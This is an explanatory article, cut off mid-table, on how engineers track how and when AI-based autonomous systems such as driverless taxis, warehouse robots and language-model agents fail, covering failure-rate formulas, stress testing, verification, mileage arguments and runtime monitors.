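# Tracking how and when AI-based autonomous systems fail, before release and throughout operation

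## What it means to know how and when a system fails

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless taxis, many warehouse robots, and software agents built on language models. Developers test these systems before release, but tests cover only some of the situations the systems will later face, and the software, surroundings and uses all change once operation begins. Engineers therefore keep collecting evidence about failures for as long as a system is in service. They try to establish how it fails (what goes wrong and why) and when (under which conditions, at what point, and how often). An operator needs to know both to decide, for example, whether a taxi may drive through a storm, or whether two years of good safety records are still relevant after a software update.

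AI-based autonomous systems fail in quite different ways. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in May 2026 that on faster roads its cars might slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane they might be unable to cross (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

The robot in *Stow* (2025) packs goods into the fabric bins of storage pods in a large e-commerce warehouse. Human observers gave each of 100,000 attempts one of four labels. One label was damage, and another was the "unproductive" cycle, in which the robot failed to insert the item but kept it securely in its gripper and could try again.

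Our example of a software agent is a pipeline that Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues tested in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). One agent finds a given chemical substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and returns the official hazard statements. The pipeline has failed if it leaves out a statement, even if nobody ever handles the chemical.

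### Failures, failure modes and triggering conditions

A failure is an event in which a system does not do what its makers or users require of it, whether or not harm follows. The entry *failure* (2015) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as "loss of ability to perform as required". That definition fits a driverless car less well than a pump that worked and then broke, because the car at the flooded lane may never have been able to handle that lane.

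The international standards body ISO wrote standard 21448 (ISO, 2022) for cases of this second sort, in which a road vehicle is dangerous even though every part works as built. Its sensors may be unable to make out the surroundings, its algorithms may cope badly with variation in the sensor data, or its decisions may clash with what people nearby expect. The standard calls these weaknesses "functional insufficiencies" and leaves ordinary malfunctions to an older standard, ISO 26262.

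A failure mode is a recurring way of failing. Electropedia gives the examples of a valve that does not open and a software timer that runs out too early. Car makers sort failure modes by whether a function is absent, partial, degraded over time, intermittent, unintended, excessive or late. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) examines this list and proposes adding "early". Slowing for a flood without stopping would count as a partial function. Engineers measure a failure mode in the same unit as the function, so someone must first have stated the function in measurable terms. For a "potentially untraversable" lane, that means settling how much water is too much.

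The chemical pipeline failed in two different ways. Gemini-2.5-Flash, one of three models from 2025 that Tunctürk and colleagues tried in the reading step, returned no hazard statements when it failed. When the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed, it left out one statement. A later program can easily reject an empty answer, but a missing statement is harder to detect because the rest of the list looks normal.

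Failure modes also differ in severity. *Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (2025) explains that in warehouse picking, a failed pick does little harm if the item stays undamaged in its tote, because the robot can try again. A dropped item may need a person to fetch it or may get in the way of neighbouring robots, and picking two items at once causes errors later in the process. A count of failures doesn't show these differences, so safety engineers keep a failure profile, a current list of the known failure modes for one software version, with each mode's triggering conditions, estimated rate and severity.

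A triggering condition is the circumstance that brings about a failure mode. The CCAM Taxonomy's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary of automated driving, gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway. The sign is the triggering condition, the misidentification is the cause, and the needless braking is the failure mode.

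The operational domain is the set of conditions (places, weather, speeds, tasks) in which the makers intend the system to work. Engineers usually call it the "operational design domain", and the definition in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, allows for limits on geography, time of day and the kind of traffic or road. Exposure is the amount of operation over which failures are counted, measured in miles for a taxi, attempts for a robot arm or completed tasks for an agent. Ten failures are hard to interpret without knowing whether they happened over ten thousand miles or ten million.

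### Separating "how" from "when"

The same failure mode can have several causes. In June 2026 Waymo reported that its cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It gave two reasons in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026): the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Someone watching from the roadside could not tell which had happened. Repairing the recognition software would not stop a car that recognised the zone but drove in anyway while avoiding another hazard.

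When several components work in sequence, the cause of a failure may also be far from where it appears. In the chemical pipeline, the first agent could pass on a wrong but well-formed page, which the last agent would then read without error. Tunctürk and colleagues point out that running three copies of the last agent does not protect against this, since all three receive the same bad input.

"When" a system fails can mean at least three things, and each calls for a different record. It can mean the surrounding conditions, such as heavy rain. It can also mean the moment within a task. The car at the flooded lane had already detected the water, so the failure was in what it did next. Some failures show up only well after the act that caused them. The stowing robot sometimes leaves an item hanging over the edge of its bin, which can cause problems later, when the pod moves. Finally, "when"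 can mean the point in the system's life, such as the first week after an update or the first winter in a new city. A record of this is useful only if it includes the software version.

### The failure-rate formula

Engineers can put conditions and versions together in one sum:

failure rate of version v = sum over all contexts c of p(c) × q_v(c)

A context is a kind of situation, such as dry weather or heavy rain. The share of operation that the system spends in context c is p(c), and the failure rate of version v in that context is q_v(c). Software engineers call the full set of shares the operational profile.

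Suppose a driverless car fails once per million miles in dry weather and 20 times per million miles in heavy rain. In a city where 5% of miles are driven in heavy rain, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 failures per million miles, and about half of those failures happen in heavy rain. If a wet season raises the share of miles driven in heavy rain to 20%, the overall rate more than doubles to 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 20 = 4.8 failures per million miles, even though the software hasn't changed.

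The sum holds only if the contexts cover all of the operation without overlapping, so that the shares add up to one. Shares and rates must also use the same unit of exposure, because driving slower in the rain makes rain a larger share of a car's hours than of its miles.

Situations within one context should also be about equally difficult, which is hard to arrange. Tunctürk and colleagues split their nine test substances into two with a single hazard statement and seven with several, and ran each substance ten times per model. Qwen2.5-VL-3B never failed on the first group and failed in 30 of 70 runs on the second, a rate of 43%. All 30 failures came from three substances, on which the model failed every time. The 43% therefore doesn't describe any single substance in the group, and it would rise if users asked about those three more often.

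Another drawback of their split, which they acknowledge, is that an operator could not use it to sort incoming requests, because finding out how many hazard statements a substance has requires looking up the right answer. A usable context has to be detectable from the input, as rain is for a car.

### Three ways the total changes

The mix of contexts can change, as it did in the wet season, and this can also change how often a language model fails. In tests reported in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's older model GPT-4o answered about 91% of one set of reading questions correctly and about 55% of another. By simple weighting, a user who draws 10% of questions from the harder set should see about 13% wrong answers, and a user who draws 90% from it about 41%. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 performed more evenly on the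 two sets, so its reliability depended much less on the mix. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) notes that these mixes were illustrative and had not been measured in real use. Good usage records are scarce because some groups of tasks come up rarely and privacy limits what a provider can log.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider one car operating in one city across two seasons. The roads and software stay the same, but the proportions of rain, darkness, glare and traffic change. They conclude that a description of where a system operates must include how often each condition occurs, not just which conditions are permitted.

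An operator can also deliberately change the mix of conditions its cars encounter. According to NHTSA, Waymo's interim response to the flooding problem was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps, and every affected car had the change by April 20, 2026, more than two weeks before the date on the recall report. This pushes p(c) for flooded roads towards zero without changing q_v(c). A regulator can also require such a change. California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026, days before the company issued two more recalls, over closed freeway lanes and manually directed traffic, as Sinkewicz reported in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (2026).

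A software update replaces q_v(c) with a new set of rates, and some may rise while others fall. Suppose an update to the invented car halves its failure rate in rain to 10 per million miles but raises its rate in the dry by half, to 1.5. At 5% rain, the total is 1.925 per million miles, almost the same as before. An operator who watches only the total would conclude that nothing had changed.

"Software" has to include data here. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. According to the company's first analysis, as Shaw (2026) roughly summarizes it in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, CrowdStrike had validated the code in February, the code had run well for months, and the company had released only data that night.

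Finally, the system can encounter a context that nobody listed. BSI (2023) distinguishes between the conditions a driving system is designed for and those it will encounter where it operates, and notes that it may encounter some it was not designed for. Even a rare context can raise the overall failure rate substantially. Suppose one in every thousand miles the invented car drives crosses standing water, which its engineers had not considered, and the failure rate there is 500 per million miles. The overall rate then rises from 1.95 to about 2.45 failures per million miles.

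| Invented case | Calculation | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% heavy rain | 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 | 1.95 |
| 20% heavy rain, same software | 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 20 | 4.80 |
| 5% heavy rain, updated software | 0.95 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 10 | 1.93 |
| 5% heavy rain, 0.1% standing water | 0.949 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.001 × 500 | 2.45 |

The unlisted context can also make the software appear to have got worse. If water lingers after the rain has stopped, the operator will record failures in those conditions as "dry", and the dry failure rate will seem to have risen from 1 to about 1.5, the same figure the update produced. The operator cannot tell from counts alone whether the software got worse or the car met something new, so someone has to look at the individual failures.

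### Why learned components are different

Programmers write conventional software as explicit instructions and, at least in principle, to meet a specification, a set of requirements precise enough for a program to check. Testers can check the software against each requirement. For some code, engineers can prove that it meets a requirement on every possible input.

A learned component, such as the neural network that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images, gets its behaviour from examples. Nobody has written a definition that a program could use to check which arrangements of pixels are pedestrians. The US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the consequences. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in the network to reduce its errors on a set of examples, but a network that makes no errors on those examples may still make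 them on new images. Nobody can rely on the network outside the range of its training data. That range is hard to define, partly because developers often train on data that others collected for different purposes. Existing methods also don't let engineers reliably tell whether a new input falls inside it. Given an unfamiliar input, a network will usually still return an answer in its normal form, sometimes a wrong one with high confidence. Engineers cannot find out beforehand where it will fail by reading its internal numbers.

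The committee noted that a 5% error rate counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, whereas safety standards require failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because one figure counts images and the other normally counts hours of operation. A pedestrian also appears in many successive images, so a single misreading rarely determines what the car does. The committee still considers the gap far too wide to close through better training alone, and it expects designers to build systems that tolerate considerable error in perception.

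Shaw, a software engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that much of what people need from any program, including conventional software, is never written down. It may be expertise that nobody thought to record or expectations that a client never mentioned. Engineers have always worked until the result was good enough for the purpose. Shaw sees generative AI's statistical foundation as new, because it means that assurances about the output can only be statements of probability.

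Engineers can sometimes argue from the code that a conventional component's q_v(c) is close to zero in a given context, but for a learned component they have to estimate it from exposure in each context. Retraining makes this harder because the network uses the same weights in every context, so a change that helps in the rain can alter behaviour in the dry.

### Evidence over a system's life

Engineers of safety-critical systems have traditionally followed the V-model, a sequence that leads from requirements through design and testing to deployment and maintenance. The National Academies committee contrasts it with the newer DevOps approach, a loop in which operation feeds back into development. Standards have moved in the same direction. ISO 21448 gained a clause on the operation phase only in 2022, when it replaced a 2019 predecessor. Each stage yields its own kind of evidence about failure:

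- Design produces a list of the failure modes that engineers can foresee, with little information on how often they will occur.
- Testing produces failure counts, but only for the contexts that testers thought to include and in the proportions they chose.
- Release puts a prediction on record, for one version in one operational domain, which later counts can contradict.
- Operation supplies the real shares p(c), the real failures, the alarms from runtime monitors (components that watch the system while it works) and the first sight of unlisted contexts.
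- An update allows a comparison of the rates before and after, including whether a remedy removed the failure mode it was for.
- Withdrawal closes the record for a version, and developers can search that record for failure modes that its successor may share.

Evidence gathered in one stage or season may only partly apply to the next. The estimates in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) apply only between significant software updates, and only while the environment stays the same. Read strictly, this restriction means the operator would have to start gathering evidence again after every major release.

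Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues look for a way to use the old record without trusting it completely. In their numerical example, an assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and wants to show that the car fails in at most one summer scenario in a thousand. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can claim at least 84.4% confidence. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. A winter scenario therefore counts for roughly an eighth as much as a summer one, and the benefit levels off as winter scenarios accumulate. The researchers held the software fixed and left updates to future work.

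## What testing before release can and cannot establish

A new system has no operating record, so its developers build the first failure profile from analysis, simulation and limited trials. These methods can uncover many failure modes before anyone gets hurt. They are much weaker at showing that serious failures are rare, and every software update raises some doubt about whether earlier results still apply.

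### Hazard analysis and scenario libraries

Engineers usually start with hazard analysis, in which they work out how each of the system's functions could fail and how much harm would follow. Under ISO 26262, car makers rate each hazardous event by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm, and whether the people involved could still avert the harm. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* explains that these ratings combine into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which determines how rigorous the development and checking must be.

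*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) adapts this kind of analysis to AI systems that work alongside people. Its invented example is an assistant that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The analyst draws a diagram of who does what, marks each point where the machine and the controller exchange information, and asks a fixed set of questions at each one: how often the output is acceptable, whether it varies when the input stays the same, whether a small change in the input can change it a lot, and whether performance declines gradually near the edge of the operational domain.

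The analysis identifies two failure modes at the point where the controller reads a recommendation. The recommended sequence may keep changing, or the controller may be unable to understand it in time. The analyst then traces each failure mode forwards to its effects and backwards to its causes. A controller who keeps getting incomprehensible advice may start to ignore all of it, or may follow it without understanding it. One possible cause of such advice is data from the edge of the operational domain.

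Engineers can do all of this before they have a working system, while the design is still easy to change, but they need tests to measure rates.

Testers then turn the list of failure modes into scenarios, which are short sequences of events that they can replay in a simulator or on a test track. In one scenario, for example, a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van. Experts write some scenarios by hand and generate more by varying a few quantities, such as the cyclist's speed. Testers can rerun every scenario on each new version of the system.

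The share of test scenarios that a car fails does not establish its failure rate on the road, because the testers chose the mix of scenarios. Safety specialists from industry and universities noted at a seminar that test cases generated from an incomplete specification have the same gaps (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*). Testers also need a rule for deciding whether the system behaved correctly in each case, and another for deciding when to stop testing.

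The National Academies committee put better test data early in its 2025 research agenda. Few public data sets exist for safety-critical uses of machine learning. The committee wants each new one to include a breakdown of its task into scenarios and the amount of harm that could result in each. Developers could then train a component to keep its risk (the probability of harm multiplied by its severity) below a limit for a range of scenario mixes.

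The agenda also covers shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a coincidental pattern in its training data. Test images collected in the same way will often contain the same pattern, so the network can score well for the wrong reason. The committee would like methods that prevent this, or at least detect it. Existing tools can show which part of an image led to an answer, but using them takes a lot of human labour.

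### Searching for likely failures

Simulation can also find failures that nobody has described. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because a simulator can nearly always produce some failure. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no driving software could prevent the crash.

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. They defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, and a statistical model based on radar data supplied their probabilities. The search worked like this:

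1. The simulator starts from a fixed encounter between aircraft.
2. At each one-second step t, the search algorithm picks a disturbance x_t and the simulator moves the aircraft forward.
3. The algorithm receives a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), where p is the probability of that disturbance in the current state s_t. Unlikely disturbances therefore lower its score.
4. When the run ends, the algorithm receives a fixed bonus if there was a near-collision. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft.
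5. The algorithm runs the encounter again many times, favouring choices that have scored well while still trying new ones, and returns the best run.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. So with a large enough bonus, the highest-scoring run is the one with the largest product of p(x_t | s_t) over all steps, among the runs that end in failure. The distance penalty helps the algorithm improve before it has found any failure.

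The algorithm does not need access to the system's internals. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a compiled program whose internal state they could not read. The algorithm chose the seeds for the simulator's random-number generator and could return to any earlier moment by replaying them.

A search of 100 two-aircraft encounters, with 2,000 runs each, found near-collisions in 18. A search of 100 three-aircraft encounters, with 1,000 runs each, found 25. Plain random simulation found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

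In one failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot reacted to ACAS X's advice, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft. In another, the system directed all three aircraft to climb at the same rate. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

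The researchers chose encounters that were likely to become dangerous, and the algorithm searched for failures, so the 18% is not a failure rate. The other 82 searches also don't prove that those encounters were safe. The results depend on the model of disturbances as well. In some runs, a pilot suddenly climbed or dived towards a nearby aircraft. Lee and colleagues considered this even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots receive early traffic alerts that the simulator left out.

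*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to driverless cars. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns which disturbances to choose, found more probable failures than the earlier search algorithm and found them more efficiently. The researchers left more realistic models of sensors and pedestrians for later work.

### Estimating the rate of rare failures

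Adaptive stress testing finds a triggering condition but doesn't reveal how often the failure will happen. Random simulation can estimate that, but it wastes most of its runs on uneventful cases. Importance sampling reduces the waste. Testers draw dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in reality, then give each result a weight that corrects for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × sum over runs i of f(x_i) × p(x_i) / q(x_i)

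Here N is the number of runs, f(x_i) is 1 if the system failed in scenario x_i and 0 otherwise, p(x_i) is the real probability of that scenario, and q(x_i) is the probability with which the testers drew it. The testers must give every scenario that could lead to a failure some chance of being drawn.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out without looking in one of every 1,000 street crossings, and a car hits the pedestrian in 10% of those cases. The true rate is one collision in 10,000 crossings. In 10,000 random runs, testers would see about ten such pedestrians and one collision. If they make the pedestrian step out in half of the runs instead, they will see about 500 collisions. To correct for the extra pedestrians, they weight each collision by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is then 500 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0001, which equals the true rate.

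To estimate this rate to within about 20%, testers need to see roughly 96 collisions, which takes about 960,000 plain runs but only about 1,900 weighted ones. They can also reuse the weighted runs to estimate the rate in another city. If pedestrians there step out twice as often, each collision's weight doubles, which doubles the estimate.

But the testers have to guess correctly where the danger is. An ordinary crossing in this example has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so a single unexpected collision among the 5,000 ordinary runs would triple the estimate, from 0.0001 to about 0.0003. Testers who happened not to see that collision would report a rate that was far too low, and they might be confident in it because they had recorded 500 others.

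Researchers have applied importance sampling to complete driving systems in simulation. Lee and colleagues agree that it finds rare failures faster than plain sampling, but point out that it does not use information about how a failure develops step by step. Importance sampling and search work well together, since a search can suggest which scenarios to sample more heavily. Both rely on realistic probabilities and a simulator that resembles the real world closely enough.

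### How far formal verification scales

Formal verification can, in principle, prove that a failure is impossible. A neural network verifier takes a set of inputs and a required property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. A common property is that changing each pixel of an image by no more than a small amount will not alter the network's classification. The verifier calculates bounds on the possible outputs, and if these are too loose to be conclusive, it splits the problem into cases and tries again. The computation required can grow exponentially with the depth of splitting.

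The National Academies committee judged in 2025 that verification was "orders of magnitude behind" the best perception networks. Competitions tested the leading methods on small images, such as the handwritten digits in MNIST and the tiny photographs in CIFAR-10. Precise methods struggled even with medium-sized networks. The committee did not think anyone could scale them up to give meaningful safety guarantees for large language models, and it called for approaches that go beyond scaling.

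Verification is also limited by the properties it checks. Snow changes an image by more than a small amount per pixel, so a proof that covers only small pixel changes provides little evidence about driving in snow. The committee suggests training a generative model to produce changes like those snow causes, then verifying the network against them. The proof would then apply to real snow only to the extent that the generative model represents it accurately.

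The specialists at the 2024 seminar thought formal modelling of neural networks was unlikely to become feasible. But they had seen successful experiments with components that make decisions and plan paths, and they recommended verifying the monitors and other safety software around a network. A component that only has to bring a car to a safe stop can be simple enough to verify with conventional methods, though a proof that it works doesn't guarantee that it will always receive the signal to stop.

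### The mileage argument

Developers can also simply drive the car and count failures. If the probability of failure per mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)^n. Testers can reject, at 95% confidence, any F for which this chance is below 5%. Setting (1 − F)^n equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3/F

So n miles without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

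In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock used the formula to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they match human drivers in the United States in safety. For deaths, the distance was 275 million miles. The table applies the same formula to injuries and crashes, and shows the time a fleet driving two million miles a week would need.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one event | Time at 2 million miles a week |
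|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 2.6 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 weeks |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 6 days |

These are minimum distances. A single death during the test would raise the first figure to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would require driving until about 96 deaths had occurred, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles.

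Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously by 2015. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October. At that rate, the fleet can cover 275 million miles in under three years, but it drives those miles after release, with passengers on board and software that keeps changing.

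### What an update does to the evidence

One Waymo release ran from August 20, 2025 until November 5, when the company began to replace it. At two million miles a week, the release could have driven at most 22 million miles in those 11 weeks. The real figure must be lower, because NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that Waymo deployed the release broadly only in mid-September. Even 22 million miles without a death would give an upper bound of 13.6 deaths per 100 million miles, about 12 times the human rate.

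With this release, cars also sometimes drove on after stopping or starting to stop for a school bus, while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo had earlier added a feature that kept its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, and the software in some cars then classified the car as blocking the school bus. No collisions resulted, but Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations. Miles driven with earlier releases could not have revealed this behaviour, because it first appeared with the August release.

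*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) draws the strict conclusion that test evidence must come from the same software version that the safety claim covers. For machine-learning components, it considers reusing test evidence across versions probably infeasible because nobody can explain the models well enough.

In other fields, engineers and regulators have long used earlier versions of a system as evidence about new ones. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, note that assessors of mechanical systems often base their arguments about a new system on the failure history of older ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues list related principles, such as the "substantial equivalence" that US regulators accept for medical devices. These principles support the belief that a new system is no worse than the old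 one, but they do not establish how much weight that belief should have once new evidence comes in.

Conservative Bayesian inference is an attempt to calculate this. In ordinary Bayesian statistics, an assessor first states how probable every possible failure rate is, then updates those probabilities with test results. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that assessors rarely know that much, and that when failures are few, the details they make up can determine the result. Their method requires only a partial statement, which might be "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the developers' target." Of all the sets of probabilities consistent with this statement, the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

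After n miles without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the failure rate is at most p is

confidence = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

where ε is the developers' target, which is stricter than p, and θ is the assessor's starting confidence that the car meets it. The formula assumes that a good car only just meets the target and that a bad one is only just worse than p. Test miles have the most trouble telling two such cars apart.

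Suppose the target is a death rate one hundredth of the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 69 million miles without a death to reach 95%. One who starts at 50% needs about 273 million, almost the same as in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, although their confidence level measures how hard the test would be for an unsafe car to pass, whereas the Bayesian one is the probability that the car is safe enough. For the first assessor, the 22 million miles of an 11-week release, driven without a death, would raise confidence only from 90% to about 92%.

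Most of the confidence therefore has to exist before the car enters service. Zhao and colleagues suggest it could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and verifying simple safety subsystems. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message to a system safety mailing list, defends this approach as more realistic than considering only miles driven, since nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. It also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and that people still make them on far too little evidence.

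Test miles may also provide less evidence than they seem to. The formula treats each mile as an independent test, but a car that drives the same route every day keeps meeting similar situations. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens when test results may depend on one another. If an assessor starts with too little confidence, a long enough run without failures eventually reduces it, because such a run can mean either that the system is reliable or that the tests were too similar.

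Zhao and colleagues handle an update by treating the failure rates of the old and new versions as two unknowns and having the assessor state how they are likely to be related. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do the same for winter and summer driving. They support the belief that summer is no worse with the fact that difficult scenarios made up 14% of winter driving but only 9% of summer driving. Such a figure is much harder to find for a retrained network. An assessor might well have believed that Waymo's August release was no worse than its predecessor, but it was worse around school buses.

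Engineers can test this belief by searching for cases in which only the new version fails. Lee and colleagues did so with ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the search algorithm when one system had a near-collision and the other did not. Starting from 2,700 encounters, they found 28 runs in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only TCAS did. ACAS X was safer overall, with 17% to 54% fewer near-collisions in large simulations. But to avoid unnecessary alerts, it warned pilots later, which sometimes left too little time when aircraft were climbing or descending fast.

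A similar comparison of two driving releases could show which parts of the old record no longer apply. The case for keeping the rest of the record is stronger if most serious failures are prevented by a separate safety subsystem that the update does not change. Even then, a retrained network may make new kinds of errors that the subsystem was not built to catch. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept a constant failure rate only as a first approximation for small changes, and treat a thoroughly retrained component as a new case.

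### Should verification come before or after release?

In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) insist that engineers must be able to verify autonomous systems before the systems enter daily life. In their example, a car must have less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. Checking this statistically would mean putting many unverified cars on the road for a long time. They would rather break the requirement into smaller ones for the sensors, brakes and control software, which engineers can check beforehand. Larwood and colleagues also want failure analysis to happen earlier, because problems found late add time and cost.

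Others doubt that this can work in an open environment. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, point out that there are too many possible situations for exhaustive methods, and that a system in service will probably have to act in situations it has never encountered. The seminar participants agreed that some surprises are unavoidable. One of their proposals was to reverse the usual order, with engineers building a formal model from data on how the system actually behaves and then verifying the model.

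The argument for verifying a system before release is most convincing for severe harm, because collecting statistics on fatal failures means waiting for people to die. It is less convincing as a claim that verification will catch every failure. Engineers can verify only the requirements they have written down. Leahy and colleagues acknowledge that "reasonable" behaviour is very hard to specify, that exhaustive testing is impossible, and that designers will fail to anticipate some conditions.

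Nobody can test every situation, but a stopped school bus is an ordinary one, and the law is clear about what a driver must do. Developers can put hundreds of such encounters in a scenario library and rerun them before each release. They could still miss a failure like Waymo's if the software never classified the car as being in the way during those simulations. That is a reason to vary the encounters more, and it doesn't justify leaving them out.

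In practice the two sides want many of the same things. Leahy and colleagues would like a system in service to detect when changes have weakened its original verification and to warn its users. One proposal at the seminar was to use the claims in a strong safety case (a structured argument that the system is safe enough) as the starting point of a Bayesian calculation, then update it with data from the road. Both plans need substantial work before release and further checks afterwards. The early work matters because, under the conservative formula, starting at 90% confidence instead of 50% saves about 200 million miles of driving.

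People still disagree about how much risk the public should bear while the evidence accumulates. Seminar participants discussed a practice in which a company first drives a certain distance with a safety driver, then uses that record to justify driving further without one. Some thought a company could not sell a driverless car without showing that it works with nobody at the wheel. Others thought a safety driver should always be present while a company is still building confidence.

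A more cautious version keeps each stage of deployment short enough that a conservative calculation gives sufficient confidence that no failure will occur. A crash would undermine that calculation, and the participants expected that manufacturers might argue it should not count because the next software build had fixed the cause. But a fix that changes the car's behaviour enough to rule out another such crash may also have changed behaviour that the earlier miles had shown to be safe.

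## Monitors that check written rules during operation

Tests before release can at best estimate how often a system will break a rule. Even if a car keeps a safe following distance on 99% of its trips, a passenger may be on a trip where it doesn't. Runtime verification checks the trip in progress. Engineers write a requirement as a formula, and a program turns the formula into a monitor. While the system runs, the monitor checks whether signals such as speed and distance satisfy the formula.

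### From a requirement to a verdict

A monitor has data only on the part of the run that has already happened. Its verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation would keep the rule, "violated" if every possible continuation would break it, and not yet decided otherwise (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022, *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*).

If a rule must hold for a whole trip, a monitor can report "violated" as soon as the car breaks it, but can't report "satisfied" until the trip ends. For a rule such as "reach the charging station within ten minutes", the monitor can report "satisfied" as soon as the car arrives, but can't report "violated" until the ten minutes are up.

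*Increasing Confidence in Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes several uses of these monitors in robotics. Safety standards limit how close a robot may come to people and how fast it may move near them. Developers can only estimate beforehand whether their robot will comply, so the researchers added monitors that check its distance and speed while it works. Other monitors check whether a robot reached its destination, or whether the assumptions behind a formal proof still hold. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies, though the robot may still be behaving safely.

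### Signal temporal logic

Engineers often write these rules in signal temporal logic (STL). An STL formula combines conditions on measured quantities, using logical operators such as "and", "or" and "not" and time-limited operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In a driving simulation by Lindemann and colleagues, one rule required a car that drifted too far from the centre of its lane to return close to the centre within five seconds and then stay there for at least five seconds.

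STL also gives each rule a robustness value, which measures how far the system is from breaking the rule. The value is positive if the system keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. Engineers calculate it as follows:

- For a single condition, it is the margin by which the condition holds.
- For "and" and "always", it is the smallest of the values involved.
- For "or" and "eventually", it is the largest.
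- For "not", the sign changes.

Suppose the gap between a car and the vehicle ahead must always be at least the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. The monitor checks this rule at five time steps, one second apart, while the vehicle ahead brakes.

| Step | Speed (m/s) | Required gap (m) | Actual gap (m) | Margin (m) | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 30 | 42 | 12 | Not yet decided |
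| 2 | 20 | 30 | 38 | 8 | Not yet decided |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 33 | 3 | Not yet decided |
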